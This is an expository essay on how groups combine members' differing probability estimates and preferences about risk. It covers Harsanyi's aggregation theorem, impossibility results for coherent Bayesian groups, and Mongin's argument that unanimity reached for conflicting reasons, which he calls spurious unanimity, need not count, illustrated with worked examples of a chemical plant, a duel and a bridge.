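# Collective decisions about risk when people disagree on the probability of harm

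## What is being combined, and what does unanimity mean here?

Groups often have to accept or refuse a risk while their members disagree about how likely the harm is. For example, a town may have to decide whether to allow a chemical plant, or a hospital board may have to decide whether to adopt a new procedure when its doctors disagree widely about the risk. Economists, statisticians and moral philosophers have studied such decisions since the 1950s, mostly by asking how a theory of individual choice extends to groups. Each member has beliefs about the facts and a stake in the outcome. The theory concerns how a group can combine these into one ranking of its options, and how much any agreement among its members should count.

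Agreement is harder to interpret than it looks, as an invented example shows. A firm proposes a plant near two districts, North and South. The plant will leak, and the leak will reach exactly one of them. The plant's benefits leave the spared district at +1, while the district hit by the leak ends up at −9. Without the plant, both stay at 0. Each district believes there is a 0.95 probability that the leak will hit the other.

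| | Leak reaches North | Leak reaches South |
|---|---|---|
| Result for North | −9 | +1 |
| Result for South | +1 | −9 |
| North's probability | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| South's probability | 0.95 | 0.05 |

North multiplies each of its results by the probability it gives to that result, and adds:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5

South does the same calculation with the columns swapped and also gets 0.5. Refusing the plant is worth 0 to each district, so both want the plant. Yet one of them is certain to suffer badly. If a unit of gain or loss counts the same in North as in South, their combined total is −8 whichever way the leak goes.

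### Acts, states and expected utility

The number 0.5 is each district's subjective expected utility for the plant. An act is an option, here building the plant or not building it. A state is one way the unknown facts may turn out: the leak reaches North, or it reaches South. An outcome is what an act yields in a state, so building the plant yields "North spared, South struck" in the state where the leak goes south. A person's utility function u puts a number on each outcome, higher for outcomes the person prefers. The person's subjective probability p puts a number between 0 and 1 on each state, and these numbers add up to 1. For an act f and states s₁ to sₖ, with f(s₁) standing for the outcome of f in state s₁, the formula is

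EU(f) = p(s₁) × u(f(s₁)) + … + p(sₖ) × u(f(sₖ))

and the rule is to choose the act with the highest EU. Economists often use the formula to describe how people do choose. The debate over group decisions takes it in the normative sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, as a standard for how people should choose.

Utilities such as −9 represent preferences between gambles, not sums of money or counts of illnesses. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, obtain them by fixing two outcomes as the ends of a scale and finding the gamble between them that a person considers exactly as good as some third outcome. North's utilities mean that it is indifferent between no plant and a plant that strikes it with probability 0.1, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. A district that dreaded the leak more might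 be indifferent at a probability of 0.05, which would put the struck outcome at −19 on its scale. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so doubling all of North's utilities or adding 3 to each changes none of its choices.

Economists call a gamble with known odds, such as a roulette wheel, a case of "risk", and one without known odds, such as a horse race, a case of "uncertainty". Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that this usage clashes with everyday English, where a risk is a chance of loss. The plant is like the horse race. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that, in a sense, probabilities exist even there. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility, and the preferences determine a unique probability function. So it makes sense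 to speak of North's probability even without a record of past leaks. But two people can satisfy all seven axioms and hold very different probabilities, so the axioms alone don't show that either North or South is mistaken.

People can also disagree about probability and nothing else. Suppose two stakeholders must decide whether to use some system. If it works, each of them gets +1. If it fails, each gets −10, and if they leave it unused, each gets 0. They gain together and suffer together, so they have no conflict of interest at all. But stakeholder 1 puts the probability of failure at 0.01 and stakeholder 2 puts it at 0.20:

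Stakeholder 1: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89

Stakeholder 2: 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × (−10) = −1.2

Stakeholder 1 wants the system and stakeholder 2 does not, because their estimates lie on either side of the break-even probability, the probability of failure at which using the system is worth as much as not using it. Solving (1 − p) − 10p = 0 gives p = 1/11, or about 0.091. If stakeholder 2 had said 0.08, the estimates would still have differed by a factor of eight, but both stakeholders would have wanted the system.

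Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, think that much real disagreement comes from beliefs, because people share the goals of peace and prosperity but differ over how to reach them. In the shared-harm case, people have identical stakes but disagree about the act. The two districts agree on what to do, with opposed stakes and opposed beliefs.

### Unanimous preference and consent

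The Pareto principle requires a group to prefer act f to act g if every member does. The two districts, as a group, must therefore rank building the plant above not building it. The two stakeholders disagree, so the principle does not apply to them, and the group can rank the acts either way.

The case for the principle rests on individualism about value. Harsanyi, whose theorem is discussed below, denied that a state or a culture has interests that count beyond those of persons, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk read the principle as expressing that view. If North and South contain everyone the plant affects, and both prefer the plant, a group that ranks it lower seems to act on nobody's behalf.

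The Pareto principle differs from a consent rule, under which the group takes a risk only if every stakeholder approves it. Under a consent rule, stakeholder 2's refusal keeps the system unused, however much stakeholder 1 wants it. The rule therefore favours whatever happens when nobody acts. The Pareto principle does not, because a shared preference for using the system would bind the group just as a shared preference for leaving it unused would. People can also trade their approvals. A district might withhold its approval of a plant to extract a payment, whatever it privately thinks of the plant.

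Even when everybody approves of a risk, a veto rule allows the group to reject it for other reasons. Under the Pareto principle, if both districts prefer building the plant to not building it, the group must prefer building it too.

Gilboa and colleagues give an example in which the difference matters. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, and either can back down. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win, so each expects a utility of at least 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from the duel, and both consent. The Pareto principle adds that society must rank the duel above no duel. Gilboa and colleagues reject this step. They claim that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, but they do not argue that it should not take place. A person can therefore hold that consent is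 a good enough reason to let people go ahead and still doubt that the group must share their preference.

### Before and after the facts are known

Economists call a judgement *ex ante* if it comes before anyone knows the true state, and *ex post* if it comes after. The Pareto principle stated above is ex ante, since it compares acts while the state is still unknown. Under the ex post version, if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the group must prefer it too.

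The two running cases differ on this point. North and South agree ex ante but will disagree ex post in every state. If the leak goes south, for example, North will be glad of the plant and South will not. The two stakeholders disagree ex ante but are certain to agree ex post. If the system works, both will prefer having used it, and if it fails, both will wish they had not.

For a group that maximises expected utility, respecting ex ante unanimity includes respecting ex post unanimity. Mongin and Pivato explain that an outcome is equivalent to an act that yields it in every state, so a principle about all acts also covers outcomes. The reverse does not hold. A group can turn down the plant and still respect ex post unanimity, because its members do not all agree about the plant in either state.

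### Harsanyi's theorem

By the middle of the twentieth century, economists had grown wary of treating social welfare as a sum of individual utilities, because nobody could say how to measure and compare them. Abram Bergson had instead proposed a more general "social welfare function", a formula whose shape depended on the value judgements of whoever wrote it down. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi proved that fairly modest assumptions restrict the shape this function can take.

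Harsanyi assumed that every member of the group ranks acts by expected utility, and that the group does too. Such a group is coherent, meaning that its ranking is a subjective expected utility ranking with one probability and one utility function. He also assumed the Pareto principle, which the full version of the theorem needs in a slightly extended form. If every member is indifferent between two acts, so is the group, and if at least one member prefers act f to act g while nobody prefers g, the group prefers f. Harsanyi's acts are lotteries with stated odds, so, as Gilboa and colleagues point out, he also presupposed that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

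The conclusion is that the group's utility W must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. The positive numbers w₁ to wₙ are the welfare weights.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with two people and a fair coin. (What follows adapts the proof in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who use fruit.) Write (a, b) for an outcome with utility a for person 1 and b for person 2, and set the group's zero so that W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two acts:

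- Act f yields (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails.
- Act g yields (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails.

Under f the two people are lucky together, and under g exactly one of them is. But person 1 has an even chance of a and an even chance of 0 in both acts, and the same goes for person 2 and b. Each is indifferent between f and g, so by the Pareto principle the group is indifferent too. Since the group ranks acts by expected utility,

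½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

and therefore W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). The group's utility splits into one part for each person.

When person 2's utility is held at 0, acts make a difference only to person 1, so the Pareto principle requires the group to rank them as person 1 does, gambles included. W(a, 0) and a are therefore both expected utility scales for person 1. Two such scales for the same preferences can differ only in their unit and their zero. These two have the same zero, so W(a, 0) = w₁a for some positive number w₁. By the same argument, W(0, b) = w₂b, so the sum W(a, 0) + W(0, b) is w₁a + w₂b.

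The sketch assumes that one person's outcome can vary while the other's stays fixed. Harsanyi relied on this too, though according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk he made it explicit only in 1992. Other proofs do without the assumption, but then more than one set of weights may fit the same ranking. In the shared-harm case, for example, the two stakeholders always receive the same utility, so if they also agreed on the probability of harm, every choice of positive weights would produce the same ranking.

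The weights can matter a great deal in the two-district case. Suppose South came to agree with North that the probability of being struck is 0.95. North would still expect 0.5 from the plant, while South would expect 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−9) = −8.5. The group would then favour the plant only if North's weight were more than 17 times South's. Harsanyi's theorem allows this because it requires only that the weights be positive.

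The weights also mean little by themselves. The theory allows all of North's utilities to be multiplied by ten, but North's weight must then shrink to a tenth to keep the group's ranking the same. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, recounts Amartya Sen's objection on these grounds that the weights depend on which utility functions someone has picked to represent the members, whereas classical utilitarians such as Bentham wanted every person to count equally. Saying that North and South have equal weight requires a way to compare a unit of North's utility with a unit of South's, and the three assumptions don't provide one.

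Sen also objected, in an argument John Weymark developed, that these utilities come from choices between gambles, so they reflect attitudes to risk and their sum need not be a sum of well-being. If utility were the square root of well-being, two people with five units of well-being each would have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with ten units and another with none would have about 3.2, although total well-being is ten in both cases. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that "well-being" probably had no single numerical scale before decision theory, and that Harsanyi was entitled to supply one. The weighted sum holds on either view, and the dispute is about whether to call it utilitarianism.

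Harsanyi called the philosophical assumptions behind the theorem "almost trivial", but in 1967 Peter Diamond disputed the one that makes the group an expected utility maximiser. Suppose a benefit worth 1 can go either to person A for certain, or to A or B on the toss of a fair coin. With equal weights, the sum of expected utilities is 1 in both cases, so the group must be indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was clearly better because it gives B a fair chance. Harsanyi answered that a group should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Mongin and Pivato agree with Sen that this begs the question, since examples like Diamond's are a way of testing what those standards are. Diamond's objection has force, but it concerns fairness in distributing chances and arises even when everyone agrees on the odds.

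The proof depended on agreement about the coin. Both people gave heads a probability of one half, and the group used the same probability to compute its expected utility. They don't agree about the plant's leak. North gives a probability of 0.95 to the leak going south, and South gives 0.05. A coherent group needs a single probability. Can it adopt one when its members disagree, and still prefer whatever all of them prefer?

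## Can a group respect every unanimous preference and stay coherent?

A group generally cannot do both. When members disagree about both what they want and what is likely, a coherent group must either go against some unanimous preference or copy one member's ranking. The two-district case is an example of this conflict.

Give North a welfare weight w between 0 and 1, and give South 1 − w. The districts disagree about the leak, but they agree about the odds of a coin toss. Harsanyi's argument therefore applies to gambles on coins, and it makes the group's utility a weighted sum of theirs. The plant is then worth this much to the group:

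- If the leak reaches North: w × (−9) + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 − 10w
- If the leak reaches South: w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−9) = 10w − 9

The first number is negative whenever w is above 0.1, and the second whenever w is below 0.9. At equal weights both are −4. So for any weight between 0.1 and 0.9, the group loses by accepting the plant whichever way the leak goes. Refusing the plant is worth 0, so it is the better choice whether the group uses North's estimate, South's, their average, or the result of a geological survey. But both districts prefer the plant, so under the Pareto principle the group must prefer it too.

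A group with very unequal weights can stay coherent and respect the unanimous preference in this example. Suppose North's weight is 0.95 and the group adopts North's probabilities. The plant is then worth −8.5 to the group if the leak reaches North and +0.5 if it reaches South. Its expected value is 0.05 × (−8.5) + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the group wants the plant, as both districts do.

The firm now offers to shield North completely, so that North gets a benefit of 0.1 wherever the leak goes, while South still gets +1 or −9. North prefers this to no plant because it gains for certain. South agrees because it still expects 0.5 by its own probabilities. But the group uses North's probabilities, which give South an expected −8.5. The group's weighted total is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × (−8.5) = −0.33, so it rejects the proposal even though both North and South want it.

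The same construction works against any coherent group that gives positive weight to someone who disagrees with its probabilities. A package could offer that person a bet that is slightly favourable by their own probabilities but clearly unfavourable by the group's, and offer everyone else a sure gain too small to offset the bet in the group's total. Everyone would prefer to accept the package, but the group would prefer to decline it. The group can avoid this conflict only by adopting that person's probabilities or giving the person no weight. It cannot adopt both 0.05 and 0.95, so it must give one of the districts no weight.

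### The proof

The bets make the result plausible but don't show which assumptions matter. The steps below follow Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, which dates back to 1998. There are finitely many states. In each state, an act may yield a lottery with known odds instead of a definite outcome, a device that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. Person i has probabilities pᵢ and utilities uᵢ, and the group has p₀ and u₀. We scale utilities so that one reference outcome, such as having no plant, is worth 0 to every member and to the group.

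The Pareto principle comes first. If every member is indifferent between two acts, the group must be indifferent as well, so the value of an act to the group can depend only on the list of the members' expected utilities. Now let a fair coin decide between acts f and g. Everyone agrees about the coin, so each member values the toss at the midpoint between f and g, and so does the group. The same goes for a coin with any other known bias. A function that respects all such mixtures has to be a weighted sum. Writing V(f) for the group's value of act f, and Σ for a sum over people i or states s,

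V(f) = Σᵢ Σₛ wᵢ pᵢ(s) uᵢ(f(s))

Coherence gives a second formula for the same number, because the group must also be maximising expected utility with probabilities of its own:

V(f) = Σₛ p₀(s) u₀(f(s))

The rest of the proof compares the two formulas on simple acts. An act that yields x in every state involves no uncertainty, so the probabilities add up to one and drop out, which leaves

u₀(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(x)

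An act that yields x in a single state s, and the reference outcome in all the others, gives

p₀(s) u₀(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(s) uᵢ(x)

Substituting the first of these equations into the second and collecting terms, we get

Σᵢ wᵢ [p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)] uᵢ(x) = 0

for every state s and every x. This equation says that the members' disagreements with the group, once weighted, must cancel out whatever the outcome is.

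They could cancel by luck if people's utilities moved together, and the last assumption excludes this. It requires the utilities to be independent, which means that for each person there are two lotteries such that this person prefers one of them and everyone else is indifferent. Write the equation once for each of the two lotteries and subtract. All the other people's terms disappear, and what remains is

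wᵢ [p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)] × (person i's difference in utility) = 0

The difference in utility is not zero, so either wᵢ is zero or person i's probability for state s equals the group's. Since a person's weight is the same in all states, everyone with a non-zero weight must assign every state the same probability as the group. If no two members have the same probabilities, only one member can have a non-zero weight.

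The two districts meet the independence condition even though the plant never affects one of them alone. One lottery with known odds strikes North with probability 0.9 and South with probability 0.1. North values this lottery at −8, but South is indifferent between it and no plant, as either district is when its own chance of being struck is 0.1. If the odds are swapped, South values the lottery at −8 and North is indifferent.

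It may help to see what a unit of utility contributes to the weighted sum of expected utilities. With equal welfare weights, each entry is 0.5 times the district's own probability for the state:

| | One unit for North | One unit for South |
|---|---|---|
| Leak reaches North | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| Leak reaches South | 0.475 | 0.025 |

If the leak reaches North, a unit for South counts 19 times as much as a unit for North. If it reaches South, the ratio flips. So the sum that respects unanimity gives each district most of its influence in the state where that district expects to be spared, and very little in the state where it will suffer. A coherent group has one utility function for all states and must therefore trade off the districts at the same rate in each. (Some authors let the group's values vary with the state, which restores consistency at a price discussed later.)

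### When the clash does not arise

Harsanyi's theorem covers the case where everyone has the same probabilities. The group can adopt those probabilities, which makes every bracket in the equation zero, so the weights can be anything.

Identical tastes also remove the problem. In the shared-harm case both stakeholders have the same utility function, so it factors out of the equation and leaves p₀ as the weighted average of their probabilities. At equal weights the group puts the probability of failure at (0.01 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.105. Using the system is then worth 0.895 × 1 + 0.105 × (−10) = −0.155, which is also the average of the stakeholders' own values of 0.89 and −1.2. The group declines to use the system, and this choice is coherent and violates no unanimous preference. The welfare weights here also serve as belief weights. Because the two stakeholders always gain and lose together, the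 weights can't be chosen on grounds of fairness between them.

With three or more people there are further exceptions, because utilities can differ without being independent. Suppose that two people with unrelated tastes put the probability of some harm at 0.10 and 0.20, and that an official whose utility is the sum of theirs puts it at 0.50. Give the three of them weights of 1, 2 and 1. The group's utility is then 2u₁ + 3u₂. If the group puts the probability of harm at 0.30, the two formulas agree in the state where the harm occurs:

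Members: 0.10u₁ + 2 × 0.20u₂ + 0.50(u₁ + u₂) = 0.60u₁ + 0.90u₂

Group: 0.30 × (2u₁ + 3u₂) = 0.60u₁ + 0.90u₂

They agree in the other state too. This group is coherent, respects every unanimous preference, and has neither the probability nor the utility function of any member.

This solution doesn't help much, though. Each person's weight in this example has to be inversely proportional to the distance between their probability and the group's, so once the group has settled on 0.30, it can't choose weights that seem fair. The official also has to be an outlier. If the official's probability were 0.15, between the other two, no set of positive weights would work. Mongin points out that such solutions can appear whenever the independence conditions fail. These conditions always fail in a small enough model. For instance, three people's utilities can never be independent when there are only three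 possible outcomes.

### How the result developed

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described the problem in 1968, in terms of a panel of experts advising a decision maker who has no opinions of his own. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, gives a version with modified numbers. Alice and Bob compare options x and y, and there are two states:

| | Alice, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 1 | Bob, state 2 |
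|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Utility of x | 10 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Utility of y | 1 | 6 | 9 | 2 |

Two experts, Alice and Bob, compare options x and y. Alice values x at 4.4 and y at 5.0, and Bob values x at 4.1 and y at 6.9, so both recommend y. A decision maker who averages their probabilities gets 0.45 for state 1 and 0.55 for state 2. Averaging their utilities makes x worth 6 in both states, and y worth 5 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The decision maker therefore values x at 6 and y at 4.45, and chooses x, which neither expert recommended.

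Once the utilities are averaged, x beats y in both states, so y loses however the probabilities are combined, not just when they are simply averaged. Small changes to the welfare weights don't help y either, because x stays ahead in both states as long as Alice's weight is between about 0.44 and 0.7. The structure is the same as in the two-district case, but the beliefs are less extreme. Alice and Bob disagree about the states as much as members of any committee might.

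Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved a more general result than an example like Raiffa's can establish. It covers rules that produce a group probability and a group utility function from whatever beliefs and values the members submit. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values, that the group adopts any belief all members share, and that the procedure never selects an act when everyone would prefer another. Under these conditions, the rule for combining beliefs must be dictatorial, meaning that the group always adopts the beliefs of one fixed member.

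Keeping beliefs and values separate is attractive because a town's estimate of where a leak will go shouldn't depend on how much its residents dislike leaks. But this is an extra condition, and someone could avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping it. For example, they could let the group give more weight to the estimates of those with the most to lose.

That escape does not work in general, because the earlier proof does not depend on the group forming its probability from the members' probabilities alone. For one particular set of people, it covers every coherent ranking that respects their unanimous preferences, however the group arrives at it. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish established a result of this kind for two people in 1989, using lotteries with known odds. Mongin's version of the two-person case applies whenever the two people have different probabilities,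 and utility functions that are neither the same nor exact opposites once differences of scale are removed. A group that respects all their shared strict preferences must then have the same ranking as one of them. For the two districts, this leaves only North's ranking and South's.

Two people with exactly opposed tastes are an exception. If one person's gain is always the other's equal loss, they never both prefer the same outcome, but they can both favor a bet on an event whose probability they disagree about. A coherent group can sometimes respect all such agreements by adopting one person's tastes and a probability even more extreme than that person's, though nobody has proposed this as a sensible way to run a group.

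### Dictators and the two Pareto principles

Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (working paper 1993, journal version 1995) extended the result to any number of people within Savage's theory. Savage's acts do not come with lotteries, so there is no coin with agreed odds, but his axioms require that the states can be divided ever more finely. People with different probabilities can then still find some events, perhaps very contrived ones, to which they all give a probability of one half, and these can replace the coin.

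The results depend on the version of the Pareto principle. Weak Pareto applies only when every member strictly prefers f to g. Strong Pareto, the version used in Harsanyi's theorem, also applies when some or all members are indifferent.

Mongin found that, under weak Pareto, the group must have a dictator of some kind. A probability dictator is a member whose probabilities match the group's. A utility dictator is a member whose utility function matches the group's, apart from its scale. An overall dictator is both. A dictator in this sense may have no influence on the group's decisions, because the term requires only that the rankings coincide.

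The kind of dictator depends on whether the members' utilities, their probabilities, or both are independent. If the utilities are independent, everyone who counts must have the same beliefs, so there is a probability dictator. If the probabilities are independent, meaning that no member's probability function is a weighted combination of the others', everyone who counts must have the same tastes, so there is a utility dictator. If both are independent, only one person can count. Independent probabilities require at least as many states as people, so three people can't have them in a problem with two states. Their utilities may still be independent if there are enough different outcomes.

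This makes the theorem more restrictive than the phrase "probability dictator" suggests. A hospital board might sensibly take its estimate from the one doctor who has performed the procedure a thousand times. But if the other board members keep their own different estimates, and their tastes are independent, the board can use the doctor's estimate and respect every unanimous preference only by ignoring the interests of all the members whose estimates differ from the doctor's.

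If there were no two options that everyone ranked the same way, weak Pareto would hold trivially and restrict nothing, so Mongin also adds a condition of minimum agreement. In the version with lotteries, independent utilities guarantee this agreement, which is a little surprising because independence requires people's tastes to be diverse. For each person, there is a pair of lotteries that this person ranks and everyone else is indifferent between. Everyone therefore prefers an equal chance of each of the better lotteries to an equal chance of each of the worse ones.

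Even a dictatorship violates strong Pareto. Suppose the firm again shields North, this time leaving it with exactly 0 in both states, while South still gets +1 or −9. North is indifferent between this plant and no plant, and South prefers the plant. Strong Pareto therefore requires the group to prefer the plant, but a group that copies North's ranking is indifferent. In the proof, strong Pareto makes every welfare weight positive. If utilities are independent, everyone must then share the group's probabilities, so no coherent ranking satisfies the principle when members disagree on the probabilities. If the probabilities are independent instead, all members must have essentially the same utility function.

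One can also weaken the principle further, to require only that the group be indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. This allows few new possibilities. The group may then have an inverse dictator, a member whose every preference it reverses, because reversing a ranking leaves its indifferences intact.

The impossibility does not depend on Savage's somewhat unrealistic assumption of infinitely many states. Mongin's version with finitely many states reaches the same conclusions as the version in Savage's framework, with much simpler mathematics. Its proof applies to the two-district case, which has only two states.

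### Would another theory of choice help?

One possible response is to give up expected utility. Real people often violate it, especially when they don't know the odds. Many would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with unknown proportions, whichever colour they have to bet on. Some economic theories allow for this. In one, a person considers a range of probabilities and judges each act by its lowest expected utility within that range.

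Yet this change makes the problem worse. Suppose A and B know only that between 5 and 95 percent of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black, and both judge each act by its lowest possible expected utility. Under one scheme, a single draw from the urn gives a benefit worth 1 to A if the ball is red and to B if it is black. Under the other, each gets a benefit worth 0.1 for certain. In the worst case, each has a 5 percent chance of winning the draw, worth 0.05, so both prefer the certain 0.1.

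If A and B are weighted equally, however, the group gets 0.5 from the draw whatever the colour of the ball, and only 0.1 from the other scheme. A group that prefers whatever gives it more in every state must therefore choose the draw, even though A and B both prefer the other scheme. This conflict arises even though A and B have identical beliefs and the same attitude to unknown odds, because the uncertainty each of them faces cancels out when their results are added together.

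*Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) shows that the problem is general. It covers a very wide class of preferences that meet three main requirements. A person must have a complete and consistent ranking without sudden jumps, must prefer an act that is better in some state and worse in none, and must treat lotteries with known odds as expected utility theory prescribes. Most well-known alternatives to expected utility meet these requirements, including the rule that A and B followed.

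Zuber assumes that the members' tastes are independent and that the group respects strong Pareto. He proves that the group can have preferences in this class only if every member maximises expected utility and they all assign the same probabilities. The group's ranking must then be the weighted sum that Harsanyi described.

The reason is visible in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each state, where each cell holds what that person gets in that state. To respect the members' preferences, the group first works along each row to find what the act is worth to that person, then combines these values across people. To respect dominance across states, it first works down each column to find what the group gets in that state, then combines these results across states. Both procedures must rank all possible grids the same way. Zuber uses a known theorem that the only continuous solutions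 to equations of this form are essentially sums over the cells. Each cell's weight must then be the person's welfare weight multiplied by a probability for the state, and this probability must be the same for everyone.

Thibault Gajdos, Jean-Marc Tallon and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud reached a similar conclusion in 2008 for a smaller class of preferences. According to Zuber, they found that even when members had the same beliefs, their preferences could not be combined consistently unless the members and the group were all neutral towards uncertainty, as expected utility maximisers are. Mongin and Pivato independently reached much the same result as Zuber in a more general setting, but with additional technical assumptions about which alternatives are available.

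Zuber's theorem has exceptions. If the group respects only weak Pareto, it can again follow a single member. Hervé Crès, Itzhak Gilboa and Nicolas Vieille showed in 2011 that a group whose members all have the same tastes can combine their ranges of probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) allows members to have different attitudes to unknown odds, but applies the Pareto principle only where they come close to agreeing on the probabilities.

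None of these theories gives a reason to blame expected utility for the original conflict. For weights between 0.1 and 0.9, the argument against the plant relied only on the group losing in both states, so any theory that respects dominance would also reject the plant. The conflict could instead come from the Pareto principle. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), Mongin notes that the proof must apply the principle at least once where people agree for the same reasons and at least once where their reasons conflict. In the two-district case, the group's weights came from gambles on coins, where nobody's view depends on a disputed probability. But each district wants the plant because it expects the other to suffer the harm. If the principle did not cover agreements like this one, the group could refuse the plant and remain coherent.

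## Does agreement count when the reasons conflict?

Excluding the districts' agreement from the Pareto principle would keep the group coherent, but someone attached to the principle could just as well give up coherence instead. Mongin gives an argument for the exclusion that doesn't depend on the impossibility theorem. He wrote it for a conference in New Orleans in March 1997, and it influenced other economists for almost two decades before a journal published it.

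The argument concerns an observer, such as an official, who ranks options on society's behalf. It has three premises:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
3. The observer may draw only on people's preferences and their reasons for them.

It follows that only people's reasons can give the observer a reason. If everyone prefers an option for the same reasons, the observer can adopt those reasons. If the reasons conflict, the observer would need a further principle to choose between them, and premise 3 rules out such a principle. Mongin calls agreement for conflicting reasons spurious unanimity and concludes that it gives the option no support. It doesn't count against the option either. Each person may be perfectly rational, with nothing wrong in their own reasons.

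Many economists would resist premise 2, but Mongin thinks they confuse the Pareto principle with more plausible ideas. Voters may unanimously elect a candidate for tactical reasons even if many would prefer someone else, so the result's legitimacy comes from the vote rather than a shared preference. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking although stopping would be better for him, so people's preferences can differ from what is good for them. A taste for reading gives nobody a claim to more public money for libraries, and Mongin doesn't see why it would if everyone shared the taste.

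The library example is debatable, since a council surely has some reason to build what everybody in town wants. But Mongin could make the weaker claim that a shared preference is one consideration among others, which would still be enough to deny that the group must always follow it.

Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor country, L, and its fast-growing, Westernised neighbour, T. Some people in L regard its traditional way of life as backward and expect T's goods and techniques to pour across the bridge and wipe it out. The rest love the traditional way of life and think L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so they expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. An international organisation will pay for the bridge as soon as the people of L agree, and they all do. Mongin claims that the organisation should not use this agreement to justify paying.

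If the modernisers' forecast is right, the traditionalists will bitterly regret the bridge. If the traditionalists are right, the modernisers will be disappointed but no worse off than before. The organisation may still have a good case for the bridge, but it would have to work out which forecast is more accurate, and unanimous support doesn't help it do that. The case for refusing the plant is clearer because, if the districts count equally, the plant does more harm than good wherever the leak goes.

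### How disagreements cancel out

Mongin also gives a general recipe for spurious unanimity. It takes two people, an event E and two outcomes, c and d. Person 1 thinks E is more likely than not and prefers c to d. Person 2 thinks E is less likely than not and prefers d to c. Act f yields c if E happens and d if it doesn't, and act g does the reverse. If p is a person's probability for E and u is that person's utility function, then

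EU(f) − EU(g) = (2p − 1) × (u(c) − u(d))

For person 1 both factors are positive. For person 2 both are negative, so their product is again positive, and both people prefer f.

For example, suppose f is the plant, g is a plant whose leak would always hit the district that f's leak would miss, and E is the state in which f's leak reaches South. North prefers f to g by 0.9 × 10 = 9, and South prefers f to g by (−0.9) × (−10) = 9.

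In Savage's theory, the recipe works with any difference in probabilities, because people can always find an event to bet on that one of them puts above one half and the other below. In the shared-harm case, the stakeholders give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80 to the system working, so both think it more likely than not. But suppose they also have a roulette wheel, which they agree has a 0.55 chance of stopping on red whether or not the system works. Let E be the event that the system works and the wheel stops on red. Stakeholder 1 gives E a probability of 0.99 × 0.55 ≈ 0.54, while stakeholder 2 gives it 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44.

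Suppose stakeholder 1 wants a library and thinks event E is more likely than not, while stakeholder 2 wants a swimming pool and thinks E is less likely than not. Both will prefer "library if E, pool if not" to the reverse. Mongin concludes that whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity between them. This result covers all conceivable acts, so it doesn't tell us how often real committees face such a choice, and few of them let a chance event decide between two projects.

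### When someone must be wrong

The duellists of Gilboa and colleagues also agree because their disagreements cancel out. Given their utilities, each man wants to fight only if he puts his chance of winning above 5/6, or about 83 percent. In a 2001 draft, Gilboa and colleagues add that at least one of the men must be wrong. If one man's chance is above 5/6, the other's is below 1/6, so on any single estimate at least one of them should back down. Their agreement therefore depends on a mistake, even if nobody knows which man is overconfident.

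Gilboa and colleagues think the problem is conflicting beliefs. They hold that when people have conflicting interests, their probabilities can be right or wrong but their utilities cannot. Mongin objects to relying on agreement that rests on conflicting reasons of any kind, even when nobody is uncertain.

In another version of Mongin's bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end L's traditional way of life and make its poor more comfortable. Cynics want the old ways gone but would rather keep the poor as they are, because comfortable people make political demands. Sentimentalists want the poor to be more comfortable but would like to keep the old ways. Both groups think the bridge is worth building on balance. Mongin argues that an observer who agrees with them must have sided with one of the groups, so the observer's conclusion does not rest on the unanimity itself.

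Discounting agreement whenever the reasons conflict seems to go too far. A baker and a customer agree to a trade because the baker prefers the money and the customer prefers the loaf, and an observer can welcome both gains without taking sides. Mongin's groups are a harder case because they disagree about what is good for L, but the bridge is still better under any positive weighting of their utilities. The plant, by contrast, reduces weighted welfare in both states for any welfare weight between 0.1 and 0.9. North and South can't both get the gain they expect, because they can't both be right about the leak.

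Mongin considers applying the Pareto principle only when people agree for the same reasons. But he doubts that even shared beliefs are always a safe guide, because of an urn example discussed later.

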